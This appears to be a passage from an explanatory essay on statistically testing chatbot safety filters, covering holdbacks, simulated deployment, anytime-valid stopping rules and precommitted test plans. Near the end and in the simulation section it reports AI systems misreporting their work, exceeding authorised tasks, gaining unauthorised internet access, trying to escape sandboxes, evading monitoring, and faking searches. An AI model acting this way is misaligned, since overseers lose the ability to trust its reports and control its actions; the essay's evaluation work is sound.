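Even if the test works, a negative result may reflect something else that changed during the test. Suppose the filter always cuts harmful replies by 30%, but attackers become more active. Without the filter, there would be 1,000 harmful replies per million conversations in January, 1,200 in February, 1,500 in March and 1,800 in April.

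A before-and-after comparison is the easiest to run. The developer switches the filter on for everyone at the start of February and compares the months. Harm falls from 1,000 to 840 in February, a cut of only 16%, and reaches 1,050 in March, so the filter appears to have increased it. This design doesn't control for drift in the model, users or attackers. Having one judge grade the saved replies from both months controls only for drift in the judge.

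A concurrent holdback compares people with and without the filter in the same month. In March, it would find 1,050 harmful replies per million with the filter and 1,500 without, which is the correct 30% cut. The comparison cancels out any drift that changes harm by the same proportion in both groups. It can't cancel out a change that makes the filter more or less effective, such as the emergency instruction described earlier.

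In a staggered introduction, everyone eventually receives the filter, but the developer randomly chooses who gets it first. This suits a chatbot sold to organisations, where colleagues would notice if only some of them had the filter. The table shows harmful replies per million conversations in three sets of organisations. Bold marks the months after each set received the filter.

| Month | Set A | Set B | Set C |
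|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| February | **840** | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| March | **1,050** | **1,050** | 1,500 |
| April | **1,260** | **1,260** | **1,260** |

Comparing sets within February or within March gives a 30% cut, because every set experiences the same rise in attacks. But averaging all the bold cells gives 1,120 and averaging all the others gives 1,150, a cut of under 3%, because most of the filtered months came late, when attacks were more common. April can't be used to estimate the effect because every set has the filter by then. The design also doesn't remove drift that affects some organisations more than others, which could easily happen with only a few sets.

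Switching the filter on and off for everyone is useful when people can move between groups by opening new accounts. Suppose harm without the filter would rise from 1,000 on the first day to 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 on the next three. If the filter is off for two days and then on for two, its 30% cut looks like 17%. If the order is off, on, on, off, the drift affects both averages equally and the estimate is 30%. Frequent switching removes the effect of slow drift, but not of a brief attack that happens to fall on a day when the filter is on. Choosing the order at random within each block of days makes such coincidences less likely to favour the same setting repeatedly, and stops attackers from predicting when the filter will be off.

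The main weakness of switching is carryover, which Kohavi and colleagues discussed in a 2012 paper on puzzling results of web experiments. Users who learned on Monday that the chatbot blocks certain requests may not try them on Tuesday, when the filter is off. The off days then look safer than they should, which makes the filter look less effective. Ignoring data from a period after each switch helps if habits fade quickly. Switching is a poor way to test a warning meant to change people's habits permanently.

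None of these designs separates a change in the model from a change in its users if both happen between runs. Suppose the filter cut harm by 30% in March and 10% in April, and the chatbot moved to a new model in between. The developer can split April's users into four groups and run each model with and without the filter.

| Model, tested in April | Filter off | Filter on | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
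| Old | 1,000 | 700 | 30% |
| New | 600 | 540 | 10% |

Here the filter still works on the old model with April's users, so its weaker effect comes from the new model. If the cut had been 10% on both models, the developer would look for a change in users or attackers instead. This crossed design keeps drift in the users out of the comparison between models, but it works only while the provider still offers the old model. It also takes many more conversations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to detect a difference between two effects at about four times the sample needed to detect a single effect of the same size. With the same total sample, each of the four groups is half as large as a group in a simple two-group test, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large.

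### What a holdback costs

The people in a holdback group go without a protection that may work, and they usually don't know it. If the filter cuts harm by 30%, a holdback large enough for 80% power (148,000 conversations) will include about 44 harmful replies that the filter would have prevented. This might be acceptable if the replies are insults, but it is much harder to defend if they encourage suicide.

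The best argument for a holdback is that nobody yet knows whether the filter helps. It may do nothing and discourage the developer from building something better. It may also do harm by blocking a reply that would have sent a person in distress to a doctor. Medical researchers use a similar argument to justify withholding a new drug in a trial, but their patients normally agree to take part. The argument also weakens with every run that suggests the filter works.

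A smaller holdback reduces the number of preventable harmful replies. If 90% of conversations have the filter, that number falls from 44 to 28, and the same statistical power requires about 94,000 conversations in the holdback and 844,000 with the filter. The developer can also leave out children and anyone who shows signs of crisis, although the test will then provide little evidence of how well the filter protects them. Comparing a new filter with the existing one, rather than with no filter, keeps some protection for everyone.

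Guidelines for AI trials suggest offering the control group access to the AI system afterwards. Introducing a safeguard in stages similarly protects the control group later, but this does not undo any harm they suffered while waiting.

If a filter blocks finished replies, the developer can measure much of its effect without a holdback. The filter saves the replies it blocks, and judges grade them. If they find 300 harmful replies, and users saw another 700 harmful ones, the filter stopped 30% of the model's harmful replies. This figure overstates the benefit when people reword a blocked request and get a harmful reply anyway, because without the filter they would have asked only once. It also doesn't measure whether people stop asking. The developer needs a holdback only for those indirect effects, and for mitigations such as warnings that work by changing what people do.

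### Keeping the conversations and changing the model

Developers can also separate changes in the model from changes in its users by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, and an automatic grader counts several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, so the developer can compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

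The test covered four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from people who let the company use their data. When the rate of a prohibited type of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times out of 13. Predictions based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right 7 times.

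The simulation was less impressive at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did better than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better overall. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues finalized these predictions after the model's release but before they looked at the real results. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison.

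They also ran something close to an A/A test, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same, so any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Had it been perfect, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, with the remaining error due to differences between old and new conversations.

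In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it differed between successive models. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the weekly variation, and in the categories that varied most, the differences between models were larger. Still, if a developer compares one date before adding a filter with one date after, a fall in harm could easily be ordinary weekly variation.

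OpenAI used the method to test models, but a developer could use it to test a filter by regenerating the replies and passing them through the filter. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Model | Conversations | Harmful replies the filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 30% |
| April | March | 27% |
| April | April | 12% |

Changing the model lowers the figure by 3 points, and changing the conversations lowers it by another 15, so the filter has become less effective mainly because people now ask for different things. The developer learns this without exposing anyone to a harmful reply.

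Reusing real conversations also makes the model less likely to recognise a test and change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in every group of standard tests.

Regenerating replies can't show how people react, because the method stops after one new reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated more turns, but their predictions didn't meaningfully improve. That result is less reassuring for a filter, since people may reword whatever it blocks. A warning or usage limit acts mainly on users, so regenerating replies would hardly test it.

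Agents that edit files or send network requests are hard to simulate too, because the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agents' tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a GPT-5.4 judge could barely tell its responses from real ones. Old conversations also can't represent uses that don't exist yet, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

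### Carrying an effect from one date to another

A developer who tested the filter in January may want to know its effect in July without running another experiment. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, propose borrowing the answer from other experiments. Suppose the filter prevented 300 harmful replies per million conversations in January. The developer also tested a warning in both months, and it prevented 100 in January and 60 in July. If all effects grow and shrink together, then

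filter's July effect = 300 × 60/100 = 180

The second version of the method needs only a group that appears in both months, such as users with no safeguards. If that group had 1,000 harmful replies per million conversations in January and 800 in July, the estimate is 300 × 800/1,000 = 240. This is usually more precise, because an average is easier to measure than a difference between two groups. But it also assumes that the time since people first received a mitigation doesn't matter, so it fails if they gradually learn to ignore a warning. The two versions disagree here, and Parikh and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that this assumption may be wrong.

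They tried both versions on Upworthy's headline tests, leaving out the months with the faulty cache. No headline was tested twice, so they grouped the headlines by meaning into 50 clusters and treated comparisons between the same two clusters as repeats. They then used one comparison from January 2014 and one from February 2014 to predict the difference in click rate in other months of that year, and checked the predictions against real tests.

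| Starting comparison and measure | Using repeated experiments | Using a shared group |
|---|---|---|
| February, correlation with real differences | 0.97 | −0.12 |
| February, typical error in percentage points | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| January, correlation with real differences | −0.87 | 0.26 |
| January, typical error in percentage points | 1.34 | 0.81 |

Predictions from repeated experiments followed the real differences closely in one case and moved in the opposite direction in the other. Using the shared group made the intervals about a third as wide, but its predictions hardly changed from month to month. Two comparisons are too few to show how often either version works. Parikh and colleagues also calculate that departures from their assumptions could overturn the estimates even if they were much smaller than the usual monthly changes in Upworthy's click rate.

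The method has a more basic problem for a developer with a negative result, who wants to know whether a filter that did nothing in January might work in July. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the average outcome under each version of a product is a fixed number for that version multiplied by a number for the date. Harm with the filter and harm without it then rise and fall by the same proportion, so the filter's percentage cut is the same at every date. If the filter had no effect in January, the estimated effect for July is also zero, even if the filter would work by then.

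More complicated forms allow several factors to change over time, so an effect can be zero at one date and nonzero at another. With two factors, the developer needs results for the filter from two earlier dates, and results for two other experiments from those dates and the new one. A developer with that much data could probably test the filter again in July. The simple form is better suited to estimating how much harm a filter prevents in a busier month, once other evidence has shown that the filter works.

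### What to record for each run

All these comparisons depend on knowing what was in place during each run. Some of that information cannot be recovered later, especially after a provider withdraws a model. The developer should save the following at the time of each run.

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and filter versions, and the time of any change during the run |
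| Settings | The system prompt, temperature, filter threshold, documents available for retrieval, time limits and other active safeguards |
| User mix | The number of people in each group, and their country, type of account and past behaviour, all measured before the run |
| Prompts | The full set and how often each one was used, or the rule for sampling live conversations |
| Judge | The judge's version and instructions, its error rate on replies that people have graded, and the replies themselves |
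| Date | Start and end times, with any known attacks, outages or major news |
| Checks | The share of conversations the filter covered, the group sizes and the result of the positive control |

Suppose the filter cuts harm by 30% in March but only 5% in April, when the filter threshold was higher and there were twice as many new accounts. The records can't show which change weakened the filter's effect, since both happened at once. But the developer can restore the old threshold for a random half of April's users, and if the filter then cuts harm in that group by 30%, the higher threshold caused the drop.

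## When should testing stop and the mitigation be given up?

The developer could run one more test by restoring the old threshold for half of April's users, and there is always another test that might explain a bad result. The developer needs rules for when to stop, because anyone free to stop at any time can get almost any result by testing until it appears.

### Testing until the answer changes

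Repeated testing can make a useless filter look effective or a working filter look useless, and the chance of the second error grows much faster as runs are added. As calculated earlier, a filter that does nothing has a 26% chance of showing at least one significant benefit in twelve runs. If a filter cuts harm by 30% and each run has 80% power, the chance of at least one non-significant result is 20% after one run, 49% after three and 67% after five. A manager who finds the filter expensive and withdraws it after the first non-significant result will probably end up withdrawing a filter that works.

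Checking a single run repeatedly has a similar effect. Suppose the filter does nothing, and the developer tests for a significant difference at the 5% level several times, at equal intervals, as the data accumulate.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

About half of these false alarms would show a benefit and half an increase in harm. In *Best of Three Worlds*, Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024) warn that ordinary tests are at high risk of abuse in industry marketing experiments, where staff often look at results before an experiment is over.

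A sensible safety rule for stopping an experiment can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (Liang and Bojinov, 2024) gives the example of stopping an experiment once 10,000 customers have dropped out. The company may be right to stop, but it can't use a confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size, because the data determined when the experiment ended.

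### Stopping a hopeless run early

A futility rule ends a test run if the run is unlikely to show a benefit. The developer chooses the rule, and when to check it, before the run starts.

Suppose the developer plans a run of 148,000 conversations per group, which has 80% power to detect a 30% cut in harmful replies. Halfway through, each group has had 74 harmful replies. Even if the filter cuts the rate of such replies by 30% from then on, the final result has only about an 18% chance of being significant. Statisticians call this chance the conditional power.

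The developer could decide in advance to stop if the filtered group has at least as many harmful replies as the holdback at the halfway point. This would end the run early a little over half the time if the filter does nothing, and less than 3% of the time if it cuts harm by 30%. Few of the runs stopped in the second case would have gone on to show a benefit, so the rule reduces power by less than half a percentage point. It also can't increase the chance of a false success, because stopping early never counts as a success.

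A futility stop saves time and conversations, but it isn't always evidence that the filter failed. Conditional power can be low because a very small run was never likely to detect an effect. The developer still has to check whether the data rule out a worthwhile effect.

### Methods that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid method lets the developer look after every conversation and stop for any reason. One such method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that an analyst updates as data arrive. Liang and Bojinov define it by the condition

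P(the true effect at time t is in the interval Cₜ, for every t) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted error rate, such as 5%. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one planned time. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true effect at that time, so choosing a convenient moment to stop can't raise the error rate above 5%.

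The price is wider intervals. Fiez and colleagues use an interval that extends this far on either side of the estimate:

√((V + ρ) × ln((V + ρ)/(ρα²)))

Here V is the estimated variance of the accumulated difference between the groups, and ρ is a positive constant that the analyst chooses in advance to set when the interval will be most efficient. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96√V on each side of the estimate. The anytime-valid interval extends about 3.04√V at its most efficient, so it is about 55% wider and needs roughly 2.4 times as much data to become as narrow.

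If the effect varies over time, these intervals cover its average so far. Suppose the filter prevents 400 harmful replies per million conversations in March and none in April, with equal traffic in both months. At the end of April, the interval is meant to contain the two-month average, 200 per million. It does not estimate the effect in May. Constant checking solves the problem of when to stop, but a developer who wants to know about other dates still has to allow for the variance between dates.

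Many confidence sequences, including the one Liang and Bojinov propose, are approximations that become reliable as the sample grows. When harms are rare, thousands of conversations may contain only a handful of harmful replies, so the approximation could be poor early in testing.

### A test that counts incidents

A simple anytime-valid test for the chatbot filter does not need this approximation. The developer randomly assigns equal numbers of conversations to the filter and the holdback at the same time, then looks only at the harmful replies (incidents) in the order they happen.

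If the filter does nothing, each incident is equally likely to come from either group. If it cuts harm by 30%, there are 0.7 incidents in the filtered group for every one in the holdback, so the probability that the next incident comes from the filtered group is

0.7/(0.7 + 1) = 0.412

The developer starts with an evidence score of 1. Each incident in the filtered group multiplies the score by 0.5/0.412, or 1.214, because such incidents are more common if the filter does nothing. Each incident in the holdback multiplies it by 0.5/0.588, or 0.85. If the first incident is in the filtered group, the second in the holdback, and the next two in the filtered group, the score after each incident is 1.21, 1.03, 1.25 and 1.52. If the score ever reaches 20, the developer rejects the claim that the filter cuts harm by at least 30%.

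The threshold of 20 limits false rejections to 5%. If the filter cuts harm by exactly 30%, the average multiplier is

0.412 × 1.214 + 0.588 × 0.85 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If the filter cuts harm by more than 30%, the average multiplier is below 1 and the gambler's odds are even worse. The developer can therefore check the score after every incident.

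If the filter does nothing, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0158 per incident. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so rejection takes about 190 incidents on average. At 1 harmful reply per 1,000 conversations, that is about 95,000 conversations per group. The number of incidents varies, with half of all tests finishing within about 150 and one in ten taking more than about 390.

A test with a single planned analysis of the same counts would need about 194 incidents for an 80% chance of rejecting the 30% cut. The incident-by-incident test needs about 280 for the same chance, so permission to look at any time costs about 45% more incidents. (The earlier figure of 137,000 conversations per group was for a test of the absolute difference, which is less efficient than comparing the groups' shares of incidents.)

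In the earlier example with 150 harmful replies in the holdback and 145 with the filter, the final score would be about 44, enough to reject a 30% cut in harmful replies. In the example with 74 harmful replies in each group halfway through, the score would be about 10, so testing would need to continue.

The test is much slower if the filter has a small effect.

| True effect of the filter | Share of incidents in the filtered group | Chance of ever rejecting a 30% cut | Average incidents needed |
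|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more harm | 54.5% | 100% | 94 |
| No effect | 50.0% | 100% | 190 |
| 10% cut | 47.4% | 100% | 470 |
| 15% cut | 45.9% | 100% | 2,200 |
| 20% cut | 44.4% | About 46% | May never reject |
| 30% cut | 41.2% | Less than 5% | Rarely rejects |

A filter that cuts harm by 20% falls short of the developer's standard, but the score tends to shrink because the incidents look more like those of a 30% cut than of no effect. The developer can avoid an endless test by also stopping if the score falls to 1/20. Stopping there rejects the claim that the filter does nothing, again with at most a 5% chance of error. With both limits, the test takes at most about 300 incidents on average, whatever the filter's true effect. A filter that cuts harm by 16% is about equally likely to reach either limit, and either conclusion would be true because its effect is between zero and 30%. Reaching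 the lower limit doesn't show that the cut is at least 30%, so the developer may still need to estimate its size.

The test should count only real incidents, because a judge's false alarms make a filter look weaker, as shown earlier. If the judge wrongly flags 2,000 harmless replies per million conversations in each group, and the filter cuts true incidents from 1,000 to 700, the filtered group has 47.4% of all flags. The test would eventually reject the filter, although it meets the threshold. People should therefore confirm each incident without knowing which group it came from. If one user can cause dozens of incidents, the developer should also count each user only once, so that one person who keeps evading the filter can't decide the result.

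### What happens when harm rises or the filter weakens

A change in the overall harm rate doesn't invalidate the incident test. If an attack doubles the rate of harm and the filter still cuts it by 30%, incidents occur twice as often, but 41.2% of them still come from the filtered group, so the multipliers stay correct.

This depends on running the groups at the same time. Fiez and colleagues found that the performance of every version in their marketing experiments changed substantially from day to day, with trends and cycles that differed between experiments. The gaps between versions running at the same time were much more stable. Their experiments measured responses to messages, so the finding may not hold when attackers target one version, but it supports comparing versions concurrently.

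It also depends on knowing the size of the groups. If the share of conversations with the filter is q, a filter that cuts harm by 30% should account for this share of incidents:

0.7q/(0.7q + 1 − q)

With q at 90%, the share is 86%. A developer who kept using the multipliers for equal groups would reject a working filter after about 20 incidents. The correct multipliers are 1.043 for an incident with the filter and 0.73 for one in the holdback. If the filter does nothing, this version takes about 480 incidents on average instead of 190, but it needs only about 48,000 unprotected conversations instead of 95,000. The developer can change the allocation during the test, as long as each incident's multiplier uses the allocation in force when the conversation was assigned.

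Letting an algorithm make those changes can distort the comparison. Such algorithms, called multi-armed bandits, move people towards whichever version seems safer. In one case that Fiez and colleagues describe, a bandit sent most visitors to message A after eight days because A had the better overall average. Message B had done better on most days, but its average was lower because the two messages had received different shares of traffic on good and bad days. By day 14, so few people were seeing B that a standard test found no significant difference.

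Liang and Bojinov propose keeping such an experiment informative by sometimes assigning a new user with a fair coin toss instead of the algorithm. The chance of a coin toss can shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than one over the fourth root of the number of users so far. If it shrinks as one over the fifth root, for example, the 100,000th user has a 10% chance of a coin toss, and so at least a 5% chance of going to the holdback even if the algorithm would always choose the filter. If the average effect settles at a nonzero value, the confidence sequence is guaranteed to exclude zero eventually.

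A change in the filter's effect is harder to handle because it alters what a rejection means. The incident test's 5% guarantee applies only if the filter cuts harm by at least 30% throughout the test. Suppose attackers know a trick that makes the filter useless for the first two months, and the developer then fixes the filter so that it cuts harm by 40% for the next ten. If the harm without the filter is the same each month, the average cut over the year is 33%. With 100,000 conversations per group each month, there will be about 400 incidents in the first two months, and the test will have about a 90% chance of rejecting a 30% cut by then. The developer could correctly conclude from a rejection that the cut fell below 30% at some point, but not that it will average below 30% for the year.

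The test can also be slow to detect that a good filter has stopped working. After 200 incidents with a true 30% cut, the score would typically be around 0.04. If the filter then stopped working, the score would take about 390 more incidents on average to reach 20, twice as many as in a fresh test. Restarting the score every month avoids this delay, but twelve monthly tests of a filter that just meets the required cut could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false rejection. Raising the score needed for rejection from 20 to 240 keeps the total risk within 5%, but each test then takes about 350 incidents if the filter does nothing.

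### When the filter is no longer worth its cost

The evidence may never reach 20, and the developer will still have to decide what to do. Keeping the filter has a cost, such as delays and wrongly blocked replies, whether or not it works. It has a benefit only if it works. The developer should therefore drop it when

probability that it works < cost / benefit if it works

Suppose a working filter would prevent 300 harmful replies per million conversations, and the developer considers its side effects as bad as 30 such replies. The ratio of side effects to benefit is 0.1. As shown earlier, starting from even odds, one negative run at 80% power leaves a 17% chance that the filter works. Its expected benefit is then about 52 harmful replies prevented (0.17 × 300, calculated before rounding). This exceeds 30, so the developer should keep the filter and test again. A second negative run lowers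 the chance to 4% and the expected benefit to about 13, so the developer should drop it.

The number of runs needed before giving up on the filter depends on how promising it was before testing and how much is at stake. The table shows how many negative runs, each with 80% power, would bring the probability that the filter works below the ratio.

| Cost divided by benefit | Starting from a 10% chance | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
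|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A cheap filter against a severe harm is in the bottom row, so the developer should keep it through several disappointing test results. If the filter is expensive and the harm is minor, one failed test may be enough reason to give it up.

These calculations assume that every run is sound. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a shared fault, the probability that the filter works never fell below about 11%. At a ratio of 0.1, repeating the test would therefore never justify dropping the filter, but a successful positive control after the second run would.

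They also assume the effect is the same on every date. If it varies, two runs a week apart provide less evidence about next month than the table suggests. However, the earlier result of 145 harmful replies against 150 left only a 2% chance of a 30% cut. That single run was enough to fall below the ratio of 0.1, at least for the conditions on that date.

The same reasoning helps decide whether another run is worthwhile. After one negative run, there is an 82% chance that the next will also be negative. Dropping the filter would then avoid side effects equivalent to about 17 harmful replies per million conversations, after allowing for the small chance that the filter works. The expected benefit of the second run is therefore about 14 per million, or 140 if the chatbot will have ten million more conversations. The holdback for that run would cause only about 8 preventable harmful replies on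 average. Staff time also matters, but another run looks worthwhile here. It would not be if the developer planned to replace the filter next week anyway, or if no plausible result would change the decision.

### Protecting users before the verdict

The cost rule applies to keeping the old filter. A developer who learns that the filter may not work also has to decide what protection people need in the meantime, sometimes before a second test run.

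Suppose a filter is meant to prevent two serious injuries a month. One negative run at 80% power raises the chance that it does nothing from 50% to 83%. The developer should then expect about 1.7 injuries a month that a working filter would have prevented. That may justify blocking the whole topic for a month, even though many harmless conversations would be lost, and the developer can do this without claiming that the filter has failed. A 10% chance of failure could justify the same step if the possible harm were much worse.

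In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer keeps estimating how much risk its AI assistant will pose over the next month. If the forecast exceeds the permitted level, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer might need. A month would be much too long if someone could cause large-scale harm within days of getting past the safeguards.

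They check the one-month response time against a simulation. In the simulation, novices start trying to cause harm at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears, which is an easy way to get almost any request past the safeguards. They assume the assistant then behaves as though it had no safeguards. Risk rises as novices already partway through their attempts progress faster, and it crosses the permitted level after three months. A one-month response therefore leaves some margin, at least with the example's invented inputs.

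Three months isn't long enough for a thorough series of retests, because five runs that start four weeks apart take more than 16 weeks. If the developer waited for all five before adding any protection, the risk in the simulation would cross the limit before the runs finished. The developer should add protection within the month and let the runs continue.

However, a temporary safeguard can spoil those runs. Like the emergency instruction described earlier, it may stop the same harmful replies as the filter and make the filter look useless. To test the old filter alone without exposing users, the developer can run it on saved conversations with the temporary safeguard switched off. A live comparison with the safeguard on in both groups is still useful, but it measures only what the filter adds to that safeguard.

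OpenAI made a protective decision of this kind in September 2026, although it concerned a new model rather than a safeguard already in use. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within scope and in telling users about its work.

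OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 without establishing why it behaved that way or whether any particular safety measure had failed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. It also reports claims that the new version does better at professional work, but gives no new results for the behaviours that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the release whether the original problem was fixed or how many tests OpenAI ran to check.

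A temporary measure should also have a condition for ending it. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

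METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents stop hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. For a chatbot filter, a reasonable condition would be that the replacement has passed its own test, preferably one that somebody outside the team has checked.

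### What official guidance says about retesting

Official guidance offers little help in deciding how many tests to run. The NIST study by Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It lists as open questions how often to monitor a system, what should trigger a new evaluation, and when to stop re-evaluating a model. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The study does not recommend a number of tests or an interval between them.

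The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show they comply. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says its safety and security chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Many companies that run chatbots will therefore fall outside that chapter.

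Under the chapter, the timing of evaluations depends mainly on events. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers must go through a full risk-management process for major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating one. Kennedys, a law firm, adds that they should run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says a provider must repeat the full assessment of systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) before updating its model report.

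Providers also have to assess their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage these risks, at least every 12 months after release. According to Kennedys, they have to do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined it or will. An excluding result for an important safeguard could plausibly count as such grounds. But the 12-month interval doesn't determine how many negative results amount to failure, because a provider could carry out the review after testing a safeguard once or twenty times.

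A regulator would find it hard to choose one number of test runs for every safeguard. Two runs might be plenty for a filter with a steady effect, but one whose effect varies widely could need nine. The regulator could more easily require developers to state the smallest worthwhile effect, the power of each run and the rule for stopping, then check that they followed that rule.

### Stopping more tests from becoming an excuse

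One objection to this caution is that it gives companies a respectable way to avoid admitting failure. After each bad result, a company can say that the test was too small, that attackers were unusually active or that users need more time. Any of these explanations could be true, and earlier examples show how each can make a good filter look bad. But a company that doesn't want to pay for a better safeguard could use them indefinitely.

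The objection is a good reason to fix the number of runs, the deadline and the default action before the first result arrives. A plan for the chatbot filter might look like this.

| Decision | Commitment before testing |
|---|---|
| Standard | The filter has to cut confirmed harmful replies by at least 30% on average |
| Runs | Five, starting four weeks apart, with 150,000 conversations per group in each |
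| Invalid runs | A run is void only if it fails a listed check on coverage, group sizes or the positive control, and someone who hasn't seen the harm counts makes that decision |
| Replacements | At most one replacement run, which does not move the deadline |
| Analysis | One test of the average effect after the last run, allowing for variation between dates |
| Deadline | 20 weeks after the first run starts |
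| Default action | If the results haven't shown that the filter reduces harm by the deadline, the developer replaces it or restricts the feature it protects |
| Temporary protection | A stricter safeguard starts within a week if harm reaches a stated level, whatever stage the runs have reached |

The plan uses five runs because, as calculated earlier, that many will usually rule out a 30% cut if the filter has no effect on average but varies moderately between dates. The plan also fixes the size of the runs, because a company could otherwise meet its commitment with five runs too small to find anything.

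The default action after an inconclusive result may matter most. If nothing changes, a company that wants to save money benefits from weak tests, whereas if the company has to restrict a popular feature, it has a strong reason to run good ones. But if the default is too harsh, a filter that cuts harm by 30% might do badly in a series of tests by chance and be replaced by something worse, so the developer should compare any replacement with the old filter before switching.

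Fixed rules also constrain people who want the filter to fail. A product team that dislikes the delays the filter causes can't withdraw it after one bad run if the plan requires five. The team can still argue for early withdrawal if the filter is causing serious harm, but the plan should define that exception in advance too. An anytime-valid test for increased harm would let the team check continuously without invalidating the result.

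An event the plan didn't anticipate, such as the provider replacing the underlying model after the third run, may force the developer to restart the series. The developer should record the reason before seeing any results from the new model and keep the temporary protection in place. To prevent further delay, the plan can allow only one restart and set a final date after which the default action applies regardless.

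Somebody also has to be responsible for carrying out the plan. In workshops held by Rao and colleagues, participants said it was often unclear what would happen after monitoring found a problem, and asked who could act on it. For the chatbot filter, the plan should name a person with the authority to restrict the feature, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on how many people use the feature. An outside evaluator could keep a dated copy of the plan so that the company can't quietly change the deadline after a bad result.
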